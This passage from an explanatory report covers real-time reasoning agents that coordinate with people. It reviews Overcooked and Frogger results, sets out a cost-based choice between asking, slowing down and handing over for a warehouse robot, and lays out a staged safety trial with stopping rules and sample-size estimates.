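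In the first kitchen, DPT-Agent led ReAct by about 60 points with scripted partners but by only 12.5 with people. The lead probably shrank mainly because Zhang and colleagues also gave ReAct fast rules for the test with people. If so, most of the original advantage came from acting quickly rather than from understanding the partner. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that DPT-Agent doesn't consistently beat the fixed rules alone, so any trial of such a system should include a version without the language model.

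In the preprint *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (November 2026) trained the language model itself to work against the clock. The game kept moving while the model reasoned, and the model received new observations partway through its reasoning. The clock started slowly and sped up during training. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and two games, Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road.

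The table shows how often the frog crossed the road and returned safely, a task that the model hadn't practised. In the "cut off" version, the model had to act at every step, even if it hadn't finished reasoning.

| Tokens per step | Trained without a clock | Reasoning cut off | Real-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
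| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The model trained without a clock never made a bad move and failed only because cars hit the frog while the model was still thinking. The cut-off version always acted in time, and all its failures were bad moves. At 50 tokens a step, the model with real-time training failed 19.0% of games by acting too late and 11.7% by making bad moves. A trial should count these errors separately, because fixing late decisions requires a faster system, while fixing bad ones requires better reasoning.

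At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, 50 tokens would take about 2.4 seconds, although a small model may be faster. That approaches the pace of a merge. But the cars in Frogger don't respond to the frog, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could keep track of a person reacting to it.

### When the agent is unsure

An agent that hasn't decided in time still acts by default. In the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a late agent stands still in Overcooked but keeps moving in the same direction in Snake, possibly into a wall. Standing still isn't always safe either, as with the frog in the road. Designers therefore need to choose a fallback for each situation in advance. The main options are to ask, slow down or hand over to a person.

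Suppose a robot and a worker reach a crossing in the warehouse, and the robot thinks there is a probability *p* that the worker urgently needs to go first. Going first costs 10 if the worker was in a hurry, waiting costs 2 if the worker was not, and asking always costs 1. The expected costs are

going: 10*p*; waiting: 2(1 − *p*); asking: 1.

The robot should go if *p* is below 10%, wait if it is above 50%, and ask if it is in between. If the penalty for asking were above about 1.7, perhaps because the warehouse is noisy, then going or waiting would be better than asking whatever the value of *p*.

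The estimate of *p* may be unreliable. Suppose one plausible human model gives 5%, which makes going the best choice, and another gives 30%, which makes asking the best choice. The robot can then choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss, which is asking, at 1, compared with 1.9 for waiting and 3 for going. A machine that shares the person's reward, as in cooperative IRL, already has a reason to weigh these losses, but other machines need an explicit rule.

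Each fallback has its own conditions:

- Ask when the person can understand the question and answer before the robot has to commit itself. The robot also needs a plan for getting no answer.
- Slow down when there is no time for an answer and lower speed reduces the danger. This usually works in an aisle, but hard braking near the end of a slip road could cause a crash from behind.
- Hand over only if somebody is ready to take control and has time to do so. If a supervisor needs eight seconds to take over and the robot needs two seconds to stop, the handover must begin at least ten seconds before a possible collision. Otherwise the robot should stop by itself.

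A fallback can also change how people behave. If the robot gives way whenever it is unsure, staff may learn to make it unsure by stepping towards its path. The operator should record how often each fallback occurs and what happened just before it.

### A staged trial

Suppose a warehouse operator wants robots to share the aisles with staff. The operator should run the cheapest tests first, so that most failures happen before anyone is at risk. Before each stage begins, the operator should write down the rule for stopping it. The thresholds below are examples, and the right ones depend on how serious a mistake would be.

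1. **Matrix game.** Represent passing in an aisle as a choice between left and right, and include a social dilemma if the payoff check found one. Test the agent with scripted partners that each follow a different convention, and with one that changes partway through. Stop if the agent fails to adapt to any of them within ten rounds in more than 5% of runs.
2. **Simulated partners.** Use a simulator with a realistic clock, unfamiliar layouts and partners from several training methods. Include unskilled partners and some that leave objects in odd places. Stop if cross-play falls below 80% of self-play, if any partner leaves the agent stuck, or if more than 1% of decisions arrive late. On the cross-play rule, the agents with ordinary training in Gessler and colleagues' experiment would have failed in three of the five kitchens, and those with varied starts would have narrowly failed in two.
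3. **Human proxies.** Build the proxies from recordings of staff, and keep some workers' recordings aside to build the proxies used for testing. Stop if the agent doesn't beat a simple set of fixed rules. If the order of the candidate agents changes when the proxies come from different workers, collect more recordings before choosing between them.
4. **People.** Begin in a simulator or with slow, lightweight robots. Test the exact agent that the warehouse will use, in random order with the alternatives, and include new staff as well as experienced ones. Stop at once if a robot hits someone or would have done so without a supervisor's intervention. Otherwise, continue to the planned number of participants, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a false success more likely. Don't go further if the 95% interval still allows a meaningful loss compared with current practice.
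5. **Limited use.** Start with one aisle, one shift, a low speed limit and a supervisor who can stop the robots. Stop after any contact with a person, or if late decisions or fallbacks become more than half as common again as they were in the tests with people. Pause if staff block the robots more often each week, even if nobody has been hurt.

The tests with people may need to be larger than those in the Overcooked studies. If the difference between two agents' scores has a standard deviation of 40 points across participants, the operator needs about 125 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 points. Zhang and colleagues tested DPT-Agent with 36 valid participants in one kitchen and 32 in the other.

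Showing that serious accidents are rare takes much more data. If no accident occurs in *n* independent encounters, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without an accident. Repeated encounters with the same few workers provide less evidence, because those workers may have learned to avoid the robots. The operator should bring in other crews before raising the speed limit or opening more aisles. After any update that changes how the robots behave, the operator should repeat the tests, starting with the simulated partners.
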